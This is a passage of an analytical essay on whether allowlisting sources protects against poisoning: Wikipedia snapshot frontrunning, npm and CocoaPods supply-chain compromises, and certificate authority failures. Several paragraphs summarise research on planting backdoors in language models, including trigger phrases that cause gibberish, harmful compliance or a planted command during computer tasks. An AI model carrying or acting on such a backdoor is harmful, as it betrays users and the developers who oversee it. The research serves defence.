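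Many other lists no longer have an active maintainer. PubFig dates from 2010, and people were still downloading it in 2022. Only the developer who downloads the data is then left to check it. If the list has good hashes, the developer can reject every changed file without asking who owns the domain, though this loses some images, as described earlier. Hashes can't help a developer who uses an allowlist to collect new pages, because nobody has seen those pages before. Approval of the domain is then the only protection against a new owner, and it offers little protection unless the registrar or the developer has recently confirmed who holds the name.

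## Snapshots and whether an approved source vouches for its content

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a developer who knows who runs the site still does not know who wrote a given sentence. Most developers would still put it near the top of any allowlist. It has none of the ownership problems of a lapsed domain, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation publishes official copies of it.

Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, and supporters of approval can cite this in its defense. Quick removal protects people who read the live site, but Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape that site and offers snapshots instead, and a later revert doesn't change a snapshot already taken. Wikipedia can be a large part of a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's training data and 1.5% of the Pile, a later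 and more varied collection.

### What the Wikipedia study measured

The same researchers estimated how much of Wikipedia was open to frontrunning poisoning, in which a short-lived bad edit gets into a snapshot. They examined the public record of every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They made no edits themselves, because an experiment on the live site could have harmed its volunteers. They identified reverts by phrases editors commonly use when undoing a change, and measured how long the preceding edit had been live. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour.

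From these times and the snapshot records, they estimated that malicious edits could have reached up to 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, without other defences. They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers attribute the higher rates mainly to how Wikimedia made the snapshots of smaller editions, so the rates don't show that those editions have slower editors.

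Real rates would be lower. Wikipedia limits how quickly people can edit and blocks abusive internet addresses, and the researchers say that such large poisoning rates are "unlikely to ever happen". They also used hindsight to set one part of their calculation. In other respects the estimate is cautious. For example, the edit just before a revert is not always the bad one, so some vandalism was live for longer than they counted. The 6.5% is best understood as an estimate of how much the snapshot process would have let a well-prepared attacker poison, not as a forecast.

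### A valid signature on a bad edit

Suppose someone edits the article on spaniels to say that a common human painkiller is safe for dogs. An editor removes the claim ten minutes later, but Wikimedia has already copied the article into a snapshot. A user's fault report on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, shows that Wikimedia publishes checksums with its snapshots. Those checksums would match the file containing the false claim, and a signature from Wikimedia would also be valid, as with the weedkiller comment.

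The checksum even makes the error slightly harder to correct, because a developer who deletes the false claim has a file that no longer matches the official file.

### Random order and a one-day hold

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the way Wikimedia makes snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit has about a 2.5 in 24 chance of being live when its article is copied, and they estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. This assumes that a bad edit stays out once reverted.

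The second is to hold each snapshot for a time before release and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many uncaught.

These two estimates are slightly inconsistent. If 10% of bad edits last longer than a day, random order over 24 hours can protect at most 90% of articles, even if editors catch everything else immediately, so the 89.5% figure is probably a little high. Both estimates also leave out bad edits that nobody ever reverted, which are the ones a careful attacker would want.

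A much broader count, by Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, covered 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia projects and years. Editors undid 55% of them within 48 hours and 70% within 30 days, but 13% only after more than a year. Many of these edits were not vandalism. In some small Wiktionaries, more than 95% of reverts came in a later month than the edit, which probably reflects routine clean-up. The count suggests that a one-day hold would miss many slower corrections, though it does not refute the 90% estimate for English Wikipedia.

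A hold also moves trust to the moderators. If Wikimedia applied everyone's changes during the holding period, a vandal could remove good text from the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues would therefore apply only changes from trusted moderators, so someone has to keep a list of them. A dishonest or careless moderator on that list could alter the copy that every developer receives. The danger is greater in a small language edition, where one or two people may do most of the checking.

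How well a one-day hold works also depends on the moderators' workload. In a message published in March by The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Wikimedia Foundation's leader acknowledged concerns that machine-generated content could accelerate disinformation and put more pressure on volunteers, but also said that AI could help editors find vandalism. If the added disinformation and pressure outweigh that help, reverts will take longer and a one-day hold will catch less than it would have in 2022.

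### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of the snapshot system for other reasons, but there is no clear public sign that it has adopted random order or a hold.

In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to publish a new set of files beside the old ones and to publish once a month instead of twice, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new files come from a central store of page revisions. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* states two aims, to guarantee a level of service and to switch off the old export. Neither task description mentions poisoning. Another entry on Wikimedia Phabricator describes the goal as a "correct and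 complete copy" of all revisions, which would include the bad ones.

By August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* recommended the new files and labelled the old XML snapshots as deprecated. But the engineers had no plan to remove one widely used file from the old system, which contains articles without their full edit history. The 2022 estimates may not apply to the new files, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on them. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but a bad edit captured in one now stays in the latest official copy for a month.

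Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, gives developers more help. According to its *Snapshot API*, every article in its snapshots comes with "credibility signals". Its *API Data Dictionary* lists these signals, including the number of editors watching the page, the latest editor's record, and a model's estimate of the chance that someone will revert the latest edit. Some projects also mark revisions that their community has approved. In the documentation's example, 382 editors watch the article "Squirrel", and its latest edit has an estimated 39% chance of being reverted.

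The developer has to decide whether 39% is too high. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says the signals are not filters, rankings or judgements about good and bad edits. Wikimedia Enterprise also sells a live stream of changes, so a developer could download a snapshot, hold it for a week and apply the later reverts before training, but would have to choose which reverts to trust.

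### The evidence for a fixed number of documents

How much a few frozen edits matter depends on how many bad documents it takes to change a model. The main evidence that this number stays small as datasets grow is an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In that study, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

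The researchers trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. The other half were smaller models, with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, that received half or twice that amount. The researchers ran every combination three times. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training. The researchers suggest that larger models see more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example.

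In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to this second attack.

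These are still narrow behaviours. The researchers chose gibberish for the main experiment partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they caution that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned data. A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase is much less dangerous than one that quietly sabotages a task.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour closer to sabotage, in which a trigger made a model issue a planted command while working on a computer task. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times its share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. In one of several tests, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command in about 1% of attempts after pretraining. The rate rose to 16% during post-training and ended at 12.5%. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, never exceeded 4%, and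 models trained only on clean data never issued the command. The test suggests that complex behaviours are harder to plant. It does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, because the researchers fixed the share of poison.

The planted command became more frequent during post-training, especially in the larger models. The brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted, however, faded after fine-tuning on clean data, and most in the larger models. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while their two largest kept less than 15%. Developers therefore should not assume that a larger model is either safer or more vulnerable.

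Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training another model on it. Graf and colleagues also tested how this affects poisoned text. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. The best-known result on the fixed number of poisoned documents therefore concerns a kind of poison that an ordinary processing step may remove. No comparable study has established how many documents it takes to plant a plausible falsehood in models of different sizes.

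For general loss of quality, the share of poison does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly poisoned data with otherwise identical clean ones. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C* ε*ᵃ*

where ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers that vary with model size and training time. The researchers prove that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε, *a* would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Their experiments gave values of *a* that were not whole numbers, which led them to look for another explanation.

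They found one in a simplified model that they could solve exactly. There, *a* depends on *q*, which is smaller when extreme examples are more common in the data. The value of *a* is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the model's size keeps pace with the data and 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful. If *q* is 3, *a* is 0.6 in the first case and about 1.33 in the second. Removing nine tenths of the poison would then prevent about 75% of the damage in the first case and 95% in the second.

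An allowlist that removes most bad material is worthwhile against general damage, but it may do nothing to prevent a backdoor if it reduces the number of poisoned documents from 2,500 to 300.

### Open contributions on approved sites

A registrar usually approves whole sites, but a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. Wikimedia Enterprise counts about 3.2 million articles in the German Wikipedia, so 250 articles are about one in 12,700. If 99.99% of the articles were clean when Wikimedia copied them, more than 300 would still be bad. A hold that reduces bad edits to a fifth would keep the total below 250 only if fewer than 1,250 would otherwise have entered the snapshot.

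The documents in a backdoor attack all have to train the model in the same behaviour, so 250 unrelated acts of vandalism would not create a backdoor. Coordinated edits may also be easier to notice than isolated ones, at least if they have something visible in common.

Limiting the number of documents from each site would help little. To stop one site from supplying 250 bad documents, the registrar would have to accept fewer than 250 documents from it, which would exclude nearly all of Wikipedia. Limiting the number from each contributor makes more sense, but a web crawl often doesn't record who wrote what, and one person may have several accounts.

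Most approved sites have nothing like Wikipedia's volunteers. The gardening website with the false claim about the weedkiller may have one owner who reads the comments once a month. Graf and colleagues estimate that to get 250 documents into a training set through comments, someone would have to try to post on 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The 0.2% yearly risk calculated earlier for an approved source doesn't cover this, because an attacker doesn't need to compromise a site that lets strangers write on it.

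A registrar could reduce this risk by approving only the parts of a page that the site's own staff write. Separating those parts depends partly on the page's layout and software. Graf and colleagues found that most comments reached the extracted text, while automated advertisements, which also let outsiders put material on a page, never did. But excluding outside contributions can also remove useful content. A support forum, for example, would have almost nothing left without its users' replies, which are the useful part.

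### Which content checks approval can replace

Approving a source can replace a developer's own checks when someone at the source already does them well. A developer who uses Wikipedia has little reason to search every article for crude vandalism if experienced editors have had several weeks to remove it. Relying on those editors is most justified for busy articles with many watchers, and less so for obscure articles and small language editions. A newspaper's editors may also save the developer some fact-checking of its articles, but not of reader comments.

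Moderation by editors cannot replace a search for patterns across the whole dataset. Editors normally read one page at a time and ask whether it is accurate and suitable for human readers. Carlini and colleagues warn that some malicious changes could look valid to a human reviewer and affect only what a model learns, so even a conscientious moderator might approve every one of 250 such pages. Only the dataset's maintainer and the developer see all the pages together, so they must do this search.

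Poisoning is still hard to detect. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully. Finished models are also difficult to inspect. One method looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, but it works best on small models. Another tries to reconstruct the trigger, the input that sets off the planted behaviour, but this takes much more computation. For large language models, the researchers call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem too, because the models Hu and colleagues poisoned produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

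Souly and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because an attacker has to choose the poison before defenders examine the data and the model. Approving sources helps with this examination only if the developer keeps the exact snapshot and a record of where each document came from. The developer could then search the old data again when a better detection method appears, which would be impossible with only a list of approved sites.

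## Whether package registries fail at the registry or at the publisher

Package registries keep much better records than web crawls do. They record each version's registered name, publishing account and release time, so investigators can usually work out how a malicious version got in. Some intruders take over a publisher's account. Others get into the publisher's build system, which automatically turns source code into a package and sends it to the registry. An intruder might also exploit a flaw in the registry itself, in which case the publishers' own precautions would offer little protection.

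Critics of source approval say it mainly moves risk to the registrar. If they are right, package registries themselves should be a serious source of trouble. If approval mainly reduces risk, most failures should occur at individual publishers, and the registrar should help contain them.

Attackers publish most malicious packages under names of their own, which requires no failure by the registry or an existing publisher. Researchers at Databricks, a data company, examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these made up more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. The figures are monthly snapshots and probably include many downloads of clean versions. Even so, attackers get most of their reach from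 names that people already trust.

The table sorts eight public cases by what failed first.

| What failed | Case | Scale | Timing | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | axios, 31 March 2026 | Two malicious versions of one package | Noticed in about 40 minutes | Outsiders |
| Publisher's account | ChainDrop worm, 4 August 2026 | Over 400 packages | Public within about 4½ hours | Security companies |
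| Publisher's build system | TanStack, 11 May 2026 | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages | Noticed in about 20 minutes | Outsiders |
| Registry | npm publishing flaw, November 2021 | Any npm package | Present for over a year, fixed within six hours of the report | Outside researchers |
| Registry | npm intrusion, April 2022 | About 100,000 users' login details | Start unclear, GitHub investigating by 12 April | GitHub, which owns npm |
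| Registry | CocoaPods flaws, disclosed July 2024 | 1,866 ownerless packages from one flaw alone | That flaw lasted about nine years | A security company |
| Registry | Open VSX flaw, May 2025 | Any extension | Fixed 51 days after the report | A security company |
| Registry | npm trusted publishing flaw, 2026 | Over 1,500 packages | Fixed almost four months after the report | A security company |

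### The missing attestation at axios

JavaScript programs use axios to exchange data over the internet, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). In March 2026, attackers who posed as the founder of a company took over the lead maintainer's computer and, through it, his npm account. On 31 March they published two malicious versions of axios.

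*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's timeline. The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC. Outsiders noticed at about 01:00 and reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports. At 01:38 another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm. That person lacked the rights to lock out the stolen account (Safety, *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware*), so the project had to wait for npm's staff. They removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first release and 97 minutes after the request.

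A commenter in Kyro38's *Post Mortem* (2026), a forum thread about the attack, pointed out that every legitimate release in axios's main series had a provenance attestation, while the malicious one had none. npm still accepted it, and users' software installed it. A rule refusing unattested versions of packages whose earlier versions had attestations would have stopped this release. Refusing all unattested packages would probably exclude many honest publishers. The United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* notes that traditional security scanners would not flag the attack either, because it had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known software flaw.

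The same campaign approached other maintainers of widely used JavaScript packages, and Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about Node.js, names several of them. This is another reason approved sources may fail together, since one group of attackers can target the most valuable publishers one after another.

### Accurate attestations on TanStack's malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the automated system that builds TanStack's packages. That system published all 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attackers used permissions the build system already had and never stole an npm token, the secret that lets a program publish without a person logging in.

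The valid attestations on these packages correctly listed GitHub's hosted build service, TanStack's own repository (the project's store of source code) and its normal release procedure. A careful user who compared these details with the expected ones would have accepted the packages. The attestations could not show that the code that ran was not the code TanStack meant to run.

Both build runs that published the packages failed because the malware had broken TanStack's tests, but the attestations didn't include this evidence. SLSA says an alert for releases from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders. It later acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed for far longer if it hadn't broken the tests.

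TanStack could warn people not to use the malicious versions but could not remove them, because npm does not let publishers withdraw versions that other packages depend on. npm tightened its removal rules after the left-pad incident. devtake reports that the malicious files therefore remained available for hours, until npm acted. It also reports that seven people had the right to publish TanStack's packages, and an intruder needed the credentials of only one. If each person had a 1% chance per year of losing their credentials, the chance that at least one would lose them is 1 − 0.99⁷, or nearly 7%. Under threshold approval, by contrast, extra key holders make an attack harder.

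### What Build Level 2 leaves to the developer

Several reports said that the malicious TanStack packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA corrected this: npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2.

At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs a record of it. This protects users from an impostor who publishes a package with a similar name, because the impostor can't produce a signed record that points to the genuine repository. Level 2 does not require the service to isolate builds, so one build may be able to affect a later one, and code inside a build may be able to reach the credentials used to sign the record.

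Level 3 requires the service to prevent both. According to SLSA, a build system that met this standard would have blocked the route the TanStack attackers used.

The stricter Level 3 also moves the user's trust from each developer to the build service. At Level 2, a company whose software contains packages from 300 projects relies on 300 groups of developers to set up their builds safely, and a mistake by any of them can let an attacker in. At Level 3, the company relies on the build service to keep the projects' builds separate, even if one of the projects is careless. This is an improvement, since a specialist service should make fewer mistakes than 300 groups of volunteers, but a flaw in the service could affect all 300 projects at once.

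Level 3 also does not cover malicious source code. A perfectly isolated build of a malicious program produces a malicious package with an accurate attestation.

### The August worm

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a package that helps programs store data, and put malicious code directly into the source. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) dates the first changes to 09:00 UTC, and Penligent, a security company, puts the first malicious release at about 09:35. The project's genuine build system made that release, so it had valid provenance, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*.

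The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It collected secrets from the computers of people who installed it and used any npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of their packages, so one maintainer's account led to malicious releases from publishers who had no connection with keyv.

Early counts ranged from about 400 to more than 2,200, as Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* notes, partly because some trackers counted packages and others counted releases. A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, which matches both ends of the range. The packages normally have a combined two billion installs a month, but far fewer people will have installed an infected version. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, was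 already describing hundreds of affected packages by 14:06 UTC on the day of the attack.

npm had seen a smaller attempt years before. In July 2018 someone used one publisher's account to release an update that tried to collect other users' tokens. npm's *Incident report* estimated that about 4,500 accounts were at risk but found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any tokens.

Two other attacks in 2026 followed a similar pattern. On 19 May, intruders used one maintainer's account to publish 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026). Security researchers at Unit 42 found that at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat became malicious on 1 June, after attackers compromised an employee's GitHub account. Proulx writes in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) that "every supply-chain trust control passed"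 in the Red Hat case. The provenance recorded an unusual origin within Red Hat's own repository, but nobody had checked for that.

Account and build-system compromises can therefore overlap. In the Red Hat and keyv cases, an intruder with one person's GitHub account could use the build system to publish malicious packages. Databricks found that the most widely downloaded packages hit in the August wave were published through compromised build environments. It also found that most of the takeovers it studied left ownership records unchanged, so a public log of ownership changes would not have exposed them.

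### Flaws in the registries themselves

On 2 November 2021, two researchers told npm about a flaw that would have let someone publish a new version of any package without permission. One service could check permissions for one package while another service released a different package. GitHub fixed the flaw within six hours and stated with high confidence that nobody had exploited it maliciously since September 2020, when its records began (GitHub, 2021). The flaw was older than the records, so npm cannot determine whether anyone used it before then.

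The following spring, an intruder did get into npm's systems. The intruder started with credentials stolen from two outside companies that connect to GitHub, and eventually reached the cloud storage that holds npm's packages. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) lists what was taken, including about 100,000 users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords from a 2015 archive, and the private packages of two organisations. To find out whether the intruder had also changed public packages, GitHub examined its logs and verified the hashes of every version of every package. It concluded with confidence that nothing had been changed. So hashes are useful to a registrar even if no user ever checks them. The case also supports the warning that a registrar depends on suppliers its users may not know about.

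CocoaPods distributes code for Apple devices. It has more than 100,000 libraries, and over three million apps use it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical CocoaPods Flaws Exposed Many iOS, macOS Apps to Supply Chain Attacks*. When it moved to a central server in 2014, it asked authors to claim their packages again, but 1,866 packages were left without an owner, according to TechRepublic's *Millions of Apple Applications Were Vulnerable to CocoaPods Attack*. A stranger could have claimed them until CocoaPods fixed the problem in September 2023, a date recorded in NVD's *CVE-2024-38368* (2024). The security company that found this flaw while testing a customer's systems also found two others in the central server. CocoaPods fixed all three before the public disclosure in July 2024, but according to Endor Labs' *New CocoaPods CVEs*, nobody really knows whether attackers used them first.

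Tech Monitor reports that Open VSX distributes extensions for code editors, including several AI coding tools, to more than eight million developers. In May 2025, Koi Security told the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, that the registry's automated publishing system could expose a powerful token. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Exposed All Open VSX Repositories to Takeover* quotes Koi describing the danger as control over an entire ecosystem. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* explains that the token allowed publishing new versions of any extension, but not deleting extensions, overwriting existing versions or reaching the administrators' controls. These limits may make little difference to ordinary users, since anyone who updated an extension would still receive the new malicious version.

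The Foundation's audit shows how hard it can be to rule out abuse. Investigators looked at everything published with the token and picked out 81 versions for manual review. Twenty of these had no clear link to the list of extensions approved for automatic publishing, and most likely came from a manual procedure that the registry's operators sometimes used. The investigators found no evidence of compromise but deactivated all 81 versions as a precaution.

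The latest flaw affected npm's trusted publishing, which replaces stored tokens. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains that a publisher tells npm in advance which repository and build procedure may release a package, and npm gives that build a short-lived credential each time. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm identified the repository by its name instead of its permanent number. As with expired domains, the approval could remain valid after the publisher lost control of the name. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over ten million combined downloads. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026. Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of these packages, but a vulnerable package is not necessarily malicious.

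### What npm could do from the centre

npm's central position was mostly an advantage when the attacks came from publishers' accounts and build systems. On 19 May, the day of the attack, npm cancelled every token that could publish packages without a second login factor. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* notes that some automated publishing stopped working until maintainers made new arrangements. Without a central registry, each publisher would have had to cancel its own tokens while the worm was spreading.

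Central revocation has its own risks. After the August attack, Marinho (2026) warned in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* against revoking stolen tokens first on infected machines, because this could trigger further damage. A registrar that revoked everyone's tokens at once might cause the same damage on machines whose owners did not yet know they were infected.

npm and GitHub also made more lasting changes in 2026, which GitHub describes in an overview of its work against these attacks:

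- Staged publishing, from May, holds a new version until a human maintainer approves it with a second login factor.
- Since June, a high-impact account that changes its email address or uses a recovery code becomes read-only for 72 hours.
- npm 12, a new version of the installation tool, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user has approved them.
- Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits until a release is at least three days old. Security updates still go out immediately.

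GitHub also restricted the shared build storage involved in the TanStack attack, so that less trusted build jobs can no longer alter what a release later uses.

Staged publishing is closest to what supporters of divided control want, because an intruder in the build system can prepare a release but can't publish it alone. A maintainer makes the final decision on npm's website or with its command-line tool, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*. Since September, the maintainer can approve a version only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). But staged publishing is optional, and one maintainer's approval is enough. If the axios project had used it, the attackers might still have been able to approve their own release, because they controlled the maintainer's computer.

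The 72-hour freeze, like PyPI's checks for expired email domains, protects accounts that an intruder tries to take over through the recovery process. It does little against someone who is already using the owner's normal login.

The three-day wait may be the most useful change for ordinary users. The malicious axios versions were available for less than three hours, so a project that waited three days would have avoided them. Like the proposed one-day hold on Wikipedia snapshots, the wait helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. Attackers can go unnoticed for much longer. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes a group that had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. Dependabot's delay also applies only to the updates it proposes, so it doesn't cover packages that AI agents install. Adebayo reports Bloom's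 estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's.

### Critics, and what had changed by late 2026

Some critics think the reforms left the main weakness in place. OffSeq's *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* argued that attackers could still trick maintainers into giving up a password and a one-time code, and that publishers could still create 90-day tokens that needed no second factor. npm has since restricted these tokens. According to Akeyless, which sells tools for managing such secrets, they could no longer change accounts or organisations from 31 July 2026, and will stop working for direct publishing in January 2027.

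Others object to the concentration of power. A participant in the forum thread *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens* complained that only large platforms can become trusted publishers, and quoted PyPI's policy of supporting only those with a reasonable number of users. The policy is understandable, because each platform needs checking and PyPI has a small staff. npm added another build company, CircleCI, in April 2026. But a JavaScript project that follows all of GitHub's advice may well keep its code on GitHub, build it there, publish it to npm and receive updates through Dependabot, and Microsoft owns all four. The trouble at left-pad and RubyGems began when people used powers they already had, and these reforms give npm and GitHub more such powers.

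There is limited evidence that the reforms worked. According to Databricks, the share of malicious packages that tried to steal npm tokens peaked at 22% in March and was below 5% from May onwards. This is consistent with tokens becoming less useful to attackers, since npm had revoked its oldest type of long-lived token in December 2025 and carried out its mass cancellation in May. But the study does not show that the reforms caused the fall, and attackers may have turned to build systems instead. In one wave of attacks in June, attackers used trusted publishing to republish every package under one company's name in a single day, without a long-lived token.

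The waves did not obviously get smaller. The May and August waves each hit more than 100 legitimate packages, and the August wave followed the freeze and the launch of staged publishing. Between waves, Databricks found only a few compromised packages a month, but its figures begin in December 2025, so they can't show whether that is fewer than in earlier years.

The change to installation scripts has the best evidence. Databricks found new or altered scripts in 78% of the compromised versions, so switching scripts off by default should block a common way for malware to start. Attackers can adapt to this too. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes malware that needed no installation script because it ran when a program used the package.

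After the August worm, Singapore's cyber security agency still recommended approval through allowlists, along with integrity checks and provenance controls, in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*. This advice is reasonable as long as people understand what each control does. Requiring provenance would have exposed the first axios release, but it could not have exposed the keyv release.

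### How often the registrar was the failing party

All five of the 2026 attacks described here that put malicious code into trusted packages began with a failure at a publisher. The registry's own defences failed in five other cases, but none of these is publicly known to have led to a malicious package. On a simple count, the publisher is the usual weak point, and npm did more to limit the damage than to cause it.

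The count is a poor guide to the worst case, partly because publisher failures have a natural limit. The August worm reached 444 packages. An attacker who could publish any of the 1.63 million npm packages covered by the 2021 study would have had about 3,700 times as many to choose from. Package numbers exaggerate the gap, since keyv and related packages are far more popular than most. But registry-wide failures could still account for a large part of the total risk, even if they are hundreds of times rarer.

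A clean record is also weak evidence about events this rare. npm has run for about 16 years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at the registry were 0.5%, the figure used in the earlier calculation, the chance of getting through 16 years without one would be 0.995¹⁶, or about 92%. At 0.8%, where the allowlist in that calculation lost its advantage in the expected share of poisoned data, the chance would be 88%. At 4% it would be 52%, so npm's history is compatible with all three rates.

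Attackers may have exploited registry flaws without being detected. GitHub has no logs from before September 2020 that could show whether anyone used npm's 2021 flaw, and the same doubt remains about CocoaPods. If someone had used the npm flaw to release one malicious version of one package, users might have blamed a stolen password and treated the incident as the publisher's failure.

Luck also played a part. In four of the five registry cases, outside researchers found the flaw and reported it. If attackers found one such flaw in ten before researchers did, researchers would still be first in all four cases about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so four good outcomes would be unsurprising.

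## What certificate authority failures show about detection and recovery

Package registries provide little evidence of how quickly people notice a registrar's failure once attackers exploit it, or how much they can repair afterwards. Certificate authorities have failed more often and more seriously, and investigators have documented several cases in detail.

### How a website gets a certificate

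A certificate states that a public key belongs to a particular website. To get one, the veterinary clinic's web host creates a pair of keys, keeps the secret key on its server and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority has to check that the requester controls the clinic's domain, usually by asking them to put a certain file on the website or add a certain entry to the domain's records. If they can, the authority signs the certificate. When someone visits the site, the clinic's server presents the certificate, and the browser checks that an authority it trusts has signed it.

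A browser's root store contains the root certificates of the authorities it trusts. A root programme is the process by which a browser or operating system maker decides which roots to include. An authority normally uses its root only to sign intermediate certificates, which it then uses to sign the certificates of ordinary websites.

Almost any authority in a root store can vouch for almost any website. Even if the clinic buys its certificate from a careful authority, browsers would also accept a certificate for its domain from a careless authority the clinic has never heard of. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) warns that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk. An allowlist of data sources limits the damage more, because an intruder at an approved newspaper can poison only that newspaper's pages.

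Small certificate authorities have the same power as large ones, so any authority that fails could vouch for an impostor of any website. According to figures in Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about internet security, six organisations accounted for 98.7% of unexpired website certificates in September 2025, while Microsoft's root programme included well over 100 authorities. If 100 authorities each had the invented 0.2% yearly chance of failure used earlier for approved sources, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 18%.

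### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. After it collapsed, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the events for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip*.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and produced the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had a routine test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test was not working. It revealed a mismatch when it was restored on 19 July.

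DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, declaring them invalid. It found more on 20 and 27 July and brought in a security company, but it did not disclose the breach. On 28 July it learned that someone in Iran had checked whether one of the certificates was valid. Even so, by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the problem.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users. A Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, so it rejected one that the standard check would have accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

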